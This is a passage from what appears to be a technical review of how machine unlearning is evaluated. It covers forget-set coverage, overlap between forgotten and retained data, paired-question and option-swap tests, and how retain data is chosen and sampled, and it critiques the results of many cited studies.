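NPO has the best forget quality when it trains on the target set and the worst when it trains on the constructed one. Its updates shrink once the probability of an answer it trains on drops, which may limit the effect on facts outside the training set. Gradient ascent's updates don't shrink in this way, and it made the true answers very unlikely even when it had trained on other questions. A benchmark that gives every method the complete forget set therefore favours methods that mainly suppress the answers they train on, while an incomplete set favours methods whose effects spread further. The p-values are based on only 20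 questions per author, so the probabilities are probably more reliable.

Ma and colleagues then replaced some of the constructed pairs with true ones, keeping the total at 20. Forget quality rose for most methods, and utility stayed about the same. They attribute the improvement to better coverage, but precision probably improved too, since each true pair may have replaced something the model had made up. The experiment cannot separate the effects of coverage and precision.

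Adding more constructed pairs was less effective. Coverage, measured by how closely the constructed pairs matched the true ones, rose from 0.31 with 20 pairs to 0.41 with 40, but collecting 40 pairs took about 36 rounds of questioning, compared with six for 20. Forget quality improved as pairs were added, but utility fell for every method except preference optimization. Ma and colleagues think the extra updates caused this fall. If so, stopping the larger runs after as many updates as the smaller ones might have avoided some of it.

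A forget set can also cover every listed fact and still miss other facts that imply them. Forgetting that someone was born in France achieves little if the model still knows that they were born in Lyon. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) added supporting facts chosen to keep the model from inferring the target facts, and compared the result with an ordinary forget set enlarged to the same 236 examples. On Qwen3.5-27B, the supporting facts improved forgetting for all five methods, by between 0.033 and 0.167 on a scale from 0 to 1, but also lowered each method's score for preserving nearby knowledge, by between 0.033 and 0.112. Because the two sets were the same size, these differences came from which facts they contained.

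In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), with 50 to 100 facts in the forget set, methods that kept utility fairly stable were much better at removing the listed facts than at removing what the model could infer from related ones. Larger sets narrowed this gap, but only as the model's general ability declined.

### Text that the forget set does not contain

The same problem arises when an author wants a model to lose what it learned from a novel, including material it could reuse in new sentences. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual metrics would detect such material if it remained after unlearning. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on twelve fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then used NPO to unlearn one novel published after the model's original training. Fan-fiction sentences that were further from the novel in the model's internal representation looked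 less forgotten.

That result is ambiguous because the model had also trained on the fan fiction, which was not in the forget set. A reference model retrained without the novel would still have learned those stories.

Their main experiment uses new sentences instead. Jia and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set. They then have the model write sentences and rephrase them repeatedly, favouring words that the fine-tuned copy finds more likely and pushing the sentences away from the forget set in the model's representation. They keep a sentence only if it passes three tests:

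- Fine-tuning on the forget set makes it more likely, which suggests that the forget set teaches something relevant to it.
- It is further from its nearest neighbours in the forget set than forget examples usually are from theirs.
- The original model finds it likely enough to count as fluent.

About 100 such sentences form a surrogate set. For each of three models, Jia and colleagues built one surrogate set for the novel, one for a collection of toxic comments and one for WMDP's biology corpus. After unlearning with NPO or RMU, they compared scores on the surrogate set and the forget set, using seven metrics that don't require a retrained reference model. These included the probability of the text, tests of whether it looks like training data, and a measure of how easily the model could relearn it.

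The two average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%). The surrogate sentences looked less forgotten in 68 of these and more forgotten in nine. Differences this large appeared in 38 of 42 comparisons for the novel, 22 of 42 for WMDP and 17 of 42 for the toxic comments. The surrogates looked less forgotten in all 38 of the novel's cases. On WMDP, the surrogates scored as more forgotten in all six cases on one metric, which compares a sentence's probability with how well it compresses. The evidence for hidden leftovers is therefore strong for the novel and mixed for the other two.

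Even for the novel, the gap may overstate what unlearning missed. Language models usually assign higher probability to their own sentences than to a novelist's, and the last of the three tests removes unlikely sentences. Part of the gap could therefore have existed before unlearning, and scores from the original model would show how much. Jia and colleagues also chose hard cases on purpose, and the gap grew as they required the sentences to be further from the forget set. They were looking for counterexamples to the metrics, so 61.1% does not estimate how often unlearning fails in practice.

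These results do not necessarily contradict the coreset effect, in which a few documents are enough to suppress a whole subject, because the two studies measured different things. Pal and colleagues counted correct answers to exam questions, whereas Jia and colleagues mostly measured how well the model predicted related sentences. A model can answer the questions incorrectly and still predict such sentences well, so a coreset that matches the full set on WMDP's questions might not match it on other text about the subject.

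Jia and colleagues limit their criticism to unlearning that aims to remove knowledge. Someone who wants a phone number deleted, for example, does not need the model to forget sentences that resemble it. For books and hazardous subjects, they recommend testing on several examples that depend on the same piece of knowledge, and on data outside the forget set. They advise against adding their surrogate sentences to the forget training data, because that would be like training on the test.

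## Overlap between what is forgotten and what is kept

Unlearning affects more than the examples it trains on, and whether this helps or harms depends on what other data is close to those examples. Researchers call the closeness of forget and retain data "entanglement", and they use the word in at least three senses. The two sets can share representations, so that the model's internal activations for a forget example resemble those for a retain example. They can share facts, as when a document to forget and a document to keep report the same event. A single question can also mention something from each set, such as a forgotten author and a remembered one. A benchmark that keeps the two sets well apart makes unlearning look more precise than it is. If the sets share facts and the benchmark ignores this, good unlearning can look like failure.

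### Shared representations

Besides sorting images by memorization, Zhao and colleagues sorted them by how far the forget set overlaps with the rest inside the model. Let $\phi_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, meaning its activations just before the final classification layer, taken before unlearning. Let $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$ be the average embeddings of the forget set $D_f$ and the retain set $D_r$, and $\mu$ the average over all the training data. The Entanglement Score is

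$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}(\phi_i-\mu_r)^2+\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j\in D_f}(\phi_j-\mu_f)^2}{\frac12\big((\mu_r-\mu)^2+(\mu_f-\mu)^2\big)}.$$

The top measures how spread out each set is, and the bottom how far apart their centres are. A higher score means more overlap.

Suppose each embedding is a single number. The retain images sit at 0 and 2 and the forget images at 9 and 11, so the centres are 1 and 10 and the overall average is 5.5. Each set has a spread of 1, so the score is $2/20.25\approx0.1$. If the forget images move to 2 and 4, their centre is 3, the overall average is 2, and the score rises to $2/1=2$.

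To get forget sets with different scores, Zhao and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10's images by distance from the overall centre and took sets of 3,000 from different parts of the ranking. The outermost set scored 310 (the low partition), and two sets from further in scored 1,077 (medium) and 1,612 (high). On CIFAR-100 the equivalent scores were 964, 2,831 and 3,877.

All three partitions, even the "high" one, are much less entangled than a random forget set would be. A random set has almost the same centre as the rest of the data, and its expected score is a little over four times the number of images in it, or about 13,000 for 3,000 images. The forget sets that Zhao and colleagues sorted by memorization scored between 14,737 and 32,786 on CIFAR-10. Because the score depends on the number of images, scores for forget sets of different sizes are not comparable.

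The table gives ToW, the measure of how closely a method matches the retrained reference, on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random labelling | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Every method did worse as entanglement rose, but SCRUB's score fell by only 0.024 between the low and high partitions, while random labelling's fell by 0.324. Zhao and colleagues suggest that teaching the model a wrong label for a forget image also changes its answer for similar retain images. Their detailed results do not support this for SalUn, whose accuracy on the retain set rose from 91.4% on the low partition to almost 100% on the high one. SalUn scored badly on the high partition because it forgot too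 much, getting only 40.7% of the forget images right, against 77.3% for the retrained reference. Relabelling methods are also not always weak. On Tiny-ImageNet with a different network (VGG-16), SalUn scored 0.411 on the high partition, slightly better than plain gradient ascent at 0.379.

Doing nothing (the first row of the table) also works much less well on the high partition, because those images are more memorized on average (0.390 against 0.084) and there is more to remove. The experiment cannot fully separate that effect from entanglement. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the data and methods fixed and changing only the model. Models with less entangled representations gave better trade-offs between forgetting and retention under all three methods tested, which is better evidence that entanglement itself matters.

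### Retained classes next to the forgotten one

An average over the whole retain set can hide damage to the part closest to the forget set. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, therefore split the retain set in two. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories, each containing five narrower classes, and then made it forget one of these classes, aquarium fish. The other four kinds of fish formed the adjacent retain set, and the remaining 95 classes the remote one.

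The table gives accuracy (%) on test images. The last column is the average over all 99 retained classes, calculated from the previous two columns. DELETE is a distillation method, and GDR adjusts the forget and retain gradients where they conflict.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Remote classes | All retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.3 | 77.8 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
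| Gradient ascent | 56.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 | 79.7 |
| SCRUB | 7.0 | 54.8 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| GDR | 8.7 | 22.3 | 79.9 | 77.6 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 | 78.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 81.0 |

DELETE has better average scores than SCRUB on both forgetting and retention, but after DELETE the model recognised almost no fish. All five kinds of fish share the label "fish", and DELETE seems to have stopped the model from giving that answer. The same happened with photographs of celebrities, where the faces to forget also shared a label with their neighbours. DELETE cut accuracy on the neighbours from 89.9% to zero, while accuracy on the remote set rose from 90.8% to 94.0%.

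Cheng and colleagues' own method first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote set steady. A second stage then restores performance on the adjacent set, using only updates that should leave the other two losses unchanged. In an early version, this stage kept the average loss on aquarium fish constant but let accuracy on their training images climb back to about 19%. The model again correctly classified the images most like other fish, while its loss on the rest rose enough to keep the average the same. The final version prevents this by also penalising changes in the distribution of losses.

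Closeness to the forget set does not always cause so much damage. Cheng and colleagues also corrected a text classifier that had learned to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. The adjacent set contained harmless sentences about the same people. GDR, which had ruined recognition of other fish, reduced accuracy on these harmless sentences from 95.5% to 83.9%.

Cheng and colleagues count the near-zero scores for aquarium fish as a success because they want the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set. A reference model retrained without the forget set would probably still classify many of these images as fish, because it was trained on other fish.

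### Facts that both sets support

Suppose a newspaper asks an AI company to remove its report of an earthquake in Tokyo. The report gives the magnitude and the day, and quotes a shopkeeper nobody else interviewed. An encyclopaedia article in the retain set gives the same magnitude and day in different words. A model retrained without the report would not reproduce the newspaper's wording or the shopkeeper's remark, but it would still output the magnitude and the day when asked.

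Suppose an evaluator writes ten questions from the report, six about facts that the encyclopaedia also states and four about facts found only in the report. Leaving guesses aside, the retrained reference answers six correctly. If the evaluator counts every correct answer as a failure to forget, perfect unlearning gets a 60% failure rate, while a method that destroys all knowledge of the earthquake gets zero and looks better. If $K_f$ and $K_r$ are the facts in the forget and retain documents, the method should remove $K_f\setminus K_r$, and the evaluator should include $K_f\cap K_r$ in the retain test questions. About a third of the facts that Jiang and colleagues extracted from MUSE's forget text also occurred in its retain text, so this problem is not rare.

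Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *DUSK*, around this distinction. They invented 120 professors and wrote about them in five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a career timeline. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has twelve professors of its own. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents and then used each method to make the model forget one. The table gives word overlap with the correct answers for six of the nine methods, and average scores on six general benchmarks. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget document and subtracts the resulting change in the weights.

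| Model | Forget-only facts | Shared facts | Retain-only facts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| GradDiff | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO with retain training | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
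| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

The retrained reference kept almost all the shared facts and lost almost all the forget-only ones. No method came close to doing both. Measured against the reference, eight of the nine methods lost a larger share of the shared facts than of the retain-only facts, and RMU lost about the same share of each. The model had seen each shared fact in five documents and each retain-only fact in one, but the shared facts' presence in the forget document seems to have outweighed this repetition. Scores on the general benchmarks barely changed.

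The results are less useful for ranking the methods. Jeung and colleagues stopped each run after the first full pass that brought its score on retain-only facts below 70. Plain NPO stopped at 69.6, and the version with retain training stopped at 51.1. Plain NPO's better retention may therefore reflect where the passes happened to end.

Shared facts also affect privacy tests that compare the forget document with text the model has never seen. Even the retrained reference model predicts the forget document somewhat better than unseen text, because 60 of that document's 72 professors also appear in the documents it was trained on. The right target for such a test is therefore the reference model's score on the forget document rather than the score for unseen text.

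In DUSK, whether a fact should be forgotten or kept depends on which documents support it, but it can also depend on the kind of fact. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of J.K. Rowling, whose home address a model should forget but whose best-known work it should remember. The paper's benchmark, KnowUnDo, divides what a model knows about the same person or book into an "unlearn scope" and a "retention scope", drawing on American copyright law and American and European privacy law.

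For 60 invented authors, the unlearn scope covers their parents, email addresses and postal addresses, while the retention scope covers their name, genre, birth and awards. For 30 real books, the unlearned model should refuse to revise or extend the story but still recommend or review the book and give basic information about it. Books whose copyright has expired belong entirely to the retention scope. The unlearn scope has 987 questions in total, and the retention scope has 1,662.

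Gradient ascent and training on random labels removed the private details but also much of the public information about the same authors. Tian and colleagues did better with MemFlex, which updates only the parts of the model where the forget gradient is large and points away from the retain gradient. It raised their overall success measure by an average of 7.97%, but it forgot only a modest amount on the privacy questions.

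KnowUnDo's placement of an author's parents in the unlearn scope is a judgement, because many published biographies name the parents. Its copyright categories also reflect judgements about which requests are acceptable, since a model needs much the same knowledge of a plot to review a book as to write an unauthorised sequel. A low score on KnowUnDo can therefore mean either that a method is imprecise or that the unlearn and retention scopes draw on knowledge no method could separate.

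### Questions that mention both sides

Real users ask questions that span both the forget and retain sets. Thaker and colleagues tested this with two small changes to existing benchmarks. Both changes leave coherent questions that an ordinary user might ask, so neither is an attack.

For TOFU, the researchers joined a question about an author in the forget set to one about an author in the retain set. One pair asks for the names of a forgotten author born in Astana on a certain day in 1952 and a retained author born in Accra in 1953. The retrained reference model made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse through preference optimization refused to answer either. ECO, which scrambles a prompt when its classifier flags it, let the whole prompt through, and the model named both authors.

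They then compared answers to retain questions asked alone with answers to the same questions in a pair, using TOFU's 10% split. Where possible, they scored only the part of the output that answered the retain question. Preference optimization and ECO did well on retain questions alone but much worse on pairs, usually because they refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent scored lower on the retain questions alone but hardly changed when they were paired, so a method that looks weaker on separate questions can be more robust to pairing.

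Thaker and colleagues also changed MMLU, WMDP's retain test, by replacing one random wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget data. They left out 265 questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been right. The correct answers were unchanged, so the swap should not have made any question harder.

The change generally made the questions easier for the original Zephyr-7B, presumably because a virus is an obviously wrong answer to most of them. For the model trained with RMU, the change lowered overall accuracy by about 28 points, to near chance, and college biology accuracy by almost 30. Virology accuracy fell less because RMU had already reduced it to chance. A version of RMU with extra training against adversarial changes to the model's activations did even worse, scoring below chance in every category. RMU's good MMLU score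 in the original benchmark therefore depended on questions that happened not to mention viruses.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended both tests in BLUR, a benchmark that covers TOFU, Who's Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU. They paired forget questions with retain questions on unrelated subjects. For example, one pair asks what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror, then asks the name of a kingdom in another fantasy series. To score retention, they took the original model's answer to the retain question alone and measured what share of it reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's output.

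| Benchmark and method | Forget question | Retain question alone | Retain question in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.311 | 0.142 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.280 | 0.302 | 0.151 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.256 | 0.104 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.234 | 0.056 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.080 | 0.188 | 0.057 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.212 | 0.334 | 0.104 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.249 | 0.092 |
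| RWKU, NPO | 0.109 | 0.191 | 0.053 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.301 | 0.333 | 0.109 |

Retention fell by at least half in every row. The researchers also conclude that simple methods such as gradient ascent often match or beat newer ones. On the Harry Potter questions, gradient ascent and NPO score almost the same. On RWKU, gradient ascent retains more than NPO but also forgets less, so it may only have stopped at a different point in the same trade-off. Word overlap is also a crude guide. On Harry Potter, gradient ascent's score for the forgotten novels (0.291) is close to its score for other fiction (0.311), which suggests general damage more than selective forgetting.

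BLUR's version of the option swap draws on a list of forget terms rather than using the same one each time. RMU's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while SCRUB's rose from 59.6% to 60.2% and NPO's changed by less than a point. RMU's drop is much smaller than the 28 points Thaker and colleagues found, perhaps because many of the listed terms are rarer than "SARS-CoV-2". How a method works matters more here than how old it is. RMU trains the model to disrupt the activations that forget terms produce, wherever the terms appear, whereas methods that make those terms less likely as output may even help the model rule out options that contain them.

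BLUR also tests overlap between the forget set and data that someone might later use to fine-tune the model. None of the fine-tuning data contained the answers to the forget questions. After gradient ascent on WMDP, fine-tuning on text loosely related to the forget set raised the forget score from 0.122 to 0.310. Fine-tuning on general college biology raised it only to 0.167, and meaningless placeholder text to 0.155. Almost any further training therefore undid some of the unlearning, but related text undid far more.

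There is no agreement on whether some questions belong in the forget set or the retain set. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is about ordinary medicine, but Botox's active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential biological weapon.

### Whether these tests measure only brittleness

Reordering the options or rewording a question can change a language model's score on almost any benchmark, with or without unlearning. A sceptic could therefore argue that tests with paired questions and swapped options expose a general weakness of language models and show little about unlearning.

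For swapped options, the base-model control shows that the alteration alone cannot explain the fall in performance. The original model faced the same altered questions and generally improved, while the version unlearned with RMU collapsed. The stability of SCRUB and NPO in BLUR supports this, since it shows that training a model to forget does not always cause the problem. Thaker and colleagues point out that brittleness matters more in unlearning than on an ordinary benchmark, because one changed answer can expose private information.

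Another control, in which the swapped option is an unrelated term such as the name of a kitchen utensil, would strengthen the argument. If RMU's accuracy stayed high, the forget terms would clearly be the cause of the earlier collapse. If it collapsed again, RMU would have made the model fragile in general. Either result would count against RMU, but only the first would be evidence about overlap.

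The objection is stronger against paired questions. Thaker and colleagues show the retrained reference handling one pair correctly, but their published comparison covers only unlearned models. BLUR also lacks a reference score. It compares the answer to a pair with the untouched model's answer to the retain question alone, but doesn't report the untouched model's score on pairs, which would have been below 1. In one of BLUR's examples, the untouched model states one theorem when asked only about Euler's theorem, and begins a different one when that question follows one about a virus. Some of the fall in the table must therefore come from pairing itself, although that does not easily explain the outright refusals that Thaker and colleagues saw.

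### Connected facts and what survives

Overlap also exists within the forgotten subject, where some facts connect to many others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that whether such facts are harder to remove depends on the unlearning method.

They drew two networks, one of people, places and things in the Harry Potter novels and one of US senators from 2000 to 2010, linking names that appear together in the text. They then scored each prompt by the names in it:

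$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\sum_{n\in N_x}\mathrm{freq}(n)\times0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n)},$$

where $N_x$ is the set of names in prompt $x$, $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ is how often a name occurs in it, and $\mathrm{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from that name to the nearest central figure. A prompt that names Harry Potter once and a minor character two links away once would score $1+0.85^2\approx1.72$.

Shah and colleagues tested 1,200 prompts on each subject with four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring prompts correctly more often, with correlations between +0.39 and +0.51. After the Who's Harry Potter method, the correlations were weaker but still positive, between +0.16 and +0.33. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, they were negative for every model and both subjects, between −0.14 and −0.25. The researchers suggest this is because the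 Who's Harry Potter method hides answers without breaking the links between facts, while gradient ascent repeatedly damages the weights that well-connected facts share.

The change of sign is consistent, but the relationship is weak. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether the model answers correctly. The score also measures the prompt more than the fact. A prompt with more names offers more clues, which could explain the positive correlations. Such a prompt also looks more like the forget data, and after gradient ascent that resemblance alone might trigger the suppression, much as a virus's name disrupts models unlearned with RMU.

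To test for cause and effect, the researchers reworded prompts to add or remove names without changing what they asked. Adding names to low-scoring prompts raised the rate of correct answers from 0.11 to 0.69 after the Who's Harry Potter method and lowered it from 0.13 to 0.04 after gradient ascent. Removing names from high-scoring prompts lowered the rate from 0.74 to 0.12 after Who's Harry Potter and raised it from 0.37 to 0.62 after gradient ascent. These results support the idea that the names matter, but they don't show whether the effect comes from a fact's connections or from the clues in its prompt.

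Some of the figures also fit the account poorly. Before any rewording, the high-scoring prompts did better after gradient ascent than the low-scoring ones (0.37 against 0.13), although a negative correlation would suggest the reverse. Prompts that appealed to authority, which had the highest average scores, raised correct answers after gradient ascent by 5 to 17 points over plain questions in all eight combinations of model and subject.

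If the change of sign holds up for other methods, a forget test whose questions contain many names would favour gradient ascent over the Who's Harry Potter method, and one whose questions contain few names would narrow or reverse the difference. Evaluators could check this by varying the number of names in the questions.

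## Choosing the data and questions for retention

Developers who expect unlearning to damage facts related to the target can include similar facts in the retain training data. To check whether this worked, they need held-out test questions about the same material. Benchmarks often supply one retain set for both training and testing, but developers need to choose the training data and test questions separately.

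### Generic, related and similarly worded text

For WMDP's retain set, Li and colleagues chose general Wikipedia text over text close to the target. When the target is a person, researchers more often use facts about people in the same profession or people closely linked to the target. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) compares both kinds of facts with questions about unrelated subjects that are worded like the forget questions.

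They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten famous people. If J. K. Rowling is a target, Mark Twain shares her profession and Emma Watson is a related person. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" has the same form as a question about Rowling's birth. To measure form, Chang and Lee replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and computed

$$\mathrm{sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(s_1',s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|,|s_2'|)},$$

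where $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the masked questions and $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The two birth questions become identical after masking, so they score 1. Questions counted as having the same form at 0.75 or above. The other two neighbour sets contained only questions that scored 0.4 or below against the forget questions.

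Without any retain data, gradient ascent lowered utility by 51% on questions with the same form as the forget questions, 42% on questions about related people and 43% on questions about people in the same profession. The other three methods also lowered utility most on questions with the same form. Chang and Lee conclude that form may matter more than subject.

Their evidence for this is mixed. They report the same pattern on TOFU, but in their detailed scores, questions about authors from the ordinary retain set lost more than the similarly worded questions under three of the four methods, and about as much under NPO. On the real people, the questions with the same form also started from a higher score, so they had more to lose. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions, gradient ascent left both groups with almost the same score (0.310 for the same form and 0.313 for different forms),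 so the percentage losses differed mainly because the groups had started at 0.702 and 0.617, respectively.

They then used each neighbour set as retain training data. The table shows averages of their published utility scores for the real people. The row without retain data covers four methods, and the rows below it cover the same methods with two kinds of retain loss each.

| Retain training data | Test: related people | Test: same profession | Test: same form |
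|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.770 |
| None | 0.297 | 0.310 | 0.264 |
| Same profession | 0.297 | 0.301 | 0.286 |
| Related people | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.276 |
| Same form | 0.330 | 0.349 | 0.365 |

Retain data with the same form protected best on all three tests, but the model still lost more than half of its original score on each. Data about the same profession gave no protection on average, even for questions about that profession. Individual runs are erratic. For example, gradient ascent with a KL penalty on same-profession data scored 0.287 on same-profession questions, compared with 0.415 with no retain data. Chang and Lee also don't describe a split between training and test questions, so the 0.365 may partly come from testing on the training data. That can't explain the advantage of same-form data on the other two tests, but that advantage is small.

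Retain data worded like the forget data may also weaken forgetting. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that later fine-tuning on harmless text brought forgotten content back mainly when the text resembled the forget data in form, even if they had no topic in common. The same could happen with retain data during unlearning, although the forget loss would work against it. A developer who uses such data should check forgetting again.

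Peleg and colleagues combined several kinds of retain data in SUITE, their training corpus and test. One of its forget targets is the Challenger disaster. Some retain questions cover other facts about the shuttle, or subjects less and less related to the disaster, such as other space missions. Others have the same form as a forget question but ask about something unrelated, such as Usain Bolt's time in a race. Others share a word with the forget set, such as a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep, and the rest test general knowledge.

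SUITE was compared with a narrower corpus that had only direct forget questions and retain questions on related subjects. In the table, "facts left" is the percentage of target facts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still gave in response to at least one test question, and "retained" is average accuracy (%) on SUITE's held-out retain questions. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model to refuse forget questions and keeps its predictions on retain data close to the original model's.

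| Method | Narrow corpus: facts left | Narrow corpus: retained | SUITE: facts left | SUITE: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 40.8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 39.5 | 36 | 46.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 45.7 | 0 | 49.1 |
| RMU | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 49.8 |

GradDiff looks far more destructive than NPO with the narrow corpus, but with SUITE it both retains more and forgets more than NPO. The improvement cannot be attributed to the retain data alone, because SUITE's forget training data also include reversed questions, which give the fact and ask for the event. Peleg and colleagues also chose each method's settings from results on this same topic, so the SUITE columns are somewhat optimistic.

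### How much retain data, and how to sample it

The amount of retain data can have little effect on scores, at least on a broad exam. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, proposed a method related to RMU that moves the activations for forget data towards those of nearby retain data instead of in a random direction. They unlearned WMDP's hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B with 500 WikiText examples as retain data, then with smaller subsets. The total number of presentations stayed the same, so each example in the 25-example run appeared twenty times as often. The table gives accuracy (%) on MMLU, on MMLU questions placed after a WMDP question, and on harmless questions that follow a cue related to hazardous biology.

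| Retain examples | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question | Harmless question after a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.56 | 41.77 | 56.25 |
| 250 | 52.85 | 44.19 | 48.44 |
| 100 | 55.90 | 52.04 | 53.12 |
| 50 | 54.90 | 50.11 | 50.00 |
| 25 | 56.03 | 51.82 | 48.44 |

MMLU shows no steady decline, but the other two measures change. Accuracy after a WMDP question rises by ten points, possibly only because the model forgot less. Ling and colleagues give no forgetting score for these runs. In a separate test with the forgetting part of the method switched off, this accuracy was 55.8%. The scores in the last column are all multiples of 1/64, so that test probably has 64 questions, and the fall from 56.25% to 48.44% would mean five fewer correct answers.

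The weight on the retain loss mattered much more than the number of examples. With the weight at zero, MMLU fell to 26.8%, close to guessing. Cutting the weight from 260 to 80 barely changed MMLU (56.6% to 55.3%) but lowered accuracy after a WMDP question from 43.0% to 29.3%, a drop that a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine a small forget set with a larger retain set. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) compared the usual approaches using data about 20 little-known people from Wikipedia, with 98 forget pairs and 1,801 retain pairs. In 1:1 sampling, each pass uses all the forget pairs and an equal number of retain pairs. In cyclic sampling, each pass covers the whole retain set and repeats the forget pairs as needed. The paper's own variant, MELU, is cyclic but matches each person's forget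 pairs with retain pairs connected to the same person.

The table gives forgetting and utility scores after four passes, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30 on forgetting and 0.73 on utility.

| Sampling | GradDiff | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1, random | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.72 |
| Cyclic | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.78 |
| MELU | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.79 |

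Bushipaka and colleagues conclude that 1:1 sampling is inefficient and gives poor results, but in four passes it presents forget pairs only 392 times, compared with 7,204 for cyclic sampling. In a footnote, they report that DPO with 1:1 sampling, run for 100 passes (9,800 presentations), reached 0.79 on forgetting and 0.78 on utility, about level with the other two approaches. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the amount of training. The comparison between cyclic sampling and MELU is fairer because both use the same number of presentations. Compared with cyclic sampling, MELU clearly helped DPO, made little difference to NPO, and gave GradDiff more utility but less forgetting. Peleg and colleagues found that pairing helped every method, though they matched forget and retain questions by format.

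The sampling study also compared "direct" neighbours, such as the city where a person was born, with "indirect" ones, who share the person's profession. With GradDiff, direct neighbours gave a utility of 0.34 and indirect ones gave 0.65. The direct set was much smaller, so the type of neighbour may not be the cause of the difference. Bushipaka and colleagues recommend mixing the two, but their balanced mixture did not clearly beat indirect neighbours alone. With NPO, for example, the mixture gave about as much forgetting (0.61 against 0.60) but lower utility (0.74 against 0.78).

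### Testing on the retain training data

A retain loss that rewards correct answers can teach the model facts it did not know before unlearning. If the retain test repeats the training questions, those new facts count as retention. Peleg and colleagues measured this effect after unlearning with the narrow corpus. The table compares accuracy (%) on the retain questions used in training with accuracy on new questions about subjects equally close to the target.

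| Method | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 24.0 |
| GradDiff | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| JensUn | 26.9 | 36.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 |

NPO seems to have nearly tripled the model's knowledge when tested on the retain training questions, but on new questions the model lost more than two fifths of what it knew. The ranking of the methods also almost reverses between the two sets. NPO, PDU and GradDiff train on the correct retain answers, so they score higher on a test that repeats those questions. JensUn and RMU keep the model close to its original behaviour on retain data, whether or not its answers were right, and their scores hardly changed on either set. A benchmark that reuses its retain training questions therefore favours methods that train on the correct answers, regardless of how well they protect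 other knowledge.

If retention is tested with new questions about the subjects in the retain training data, the model can't rely on memorised answers, but it still benefits from having trained on those subjects. *RepSelect* (2026), for example, uses ten celebrities as forget targets and passages about another ten as retain training data, and its neighbour questions are also about the second ten. A good score would show that the model kept its knowledge of people it had just trained on, but would be weak evidence about other celebrities. Training on a subject to protect it is reasonable if the developer needs to keep that subject, but it is a mistake to treat the result as typical of everything else.

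### What a broad average hides

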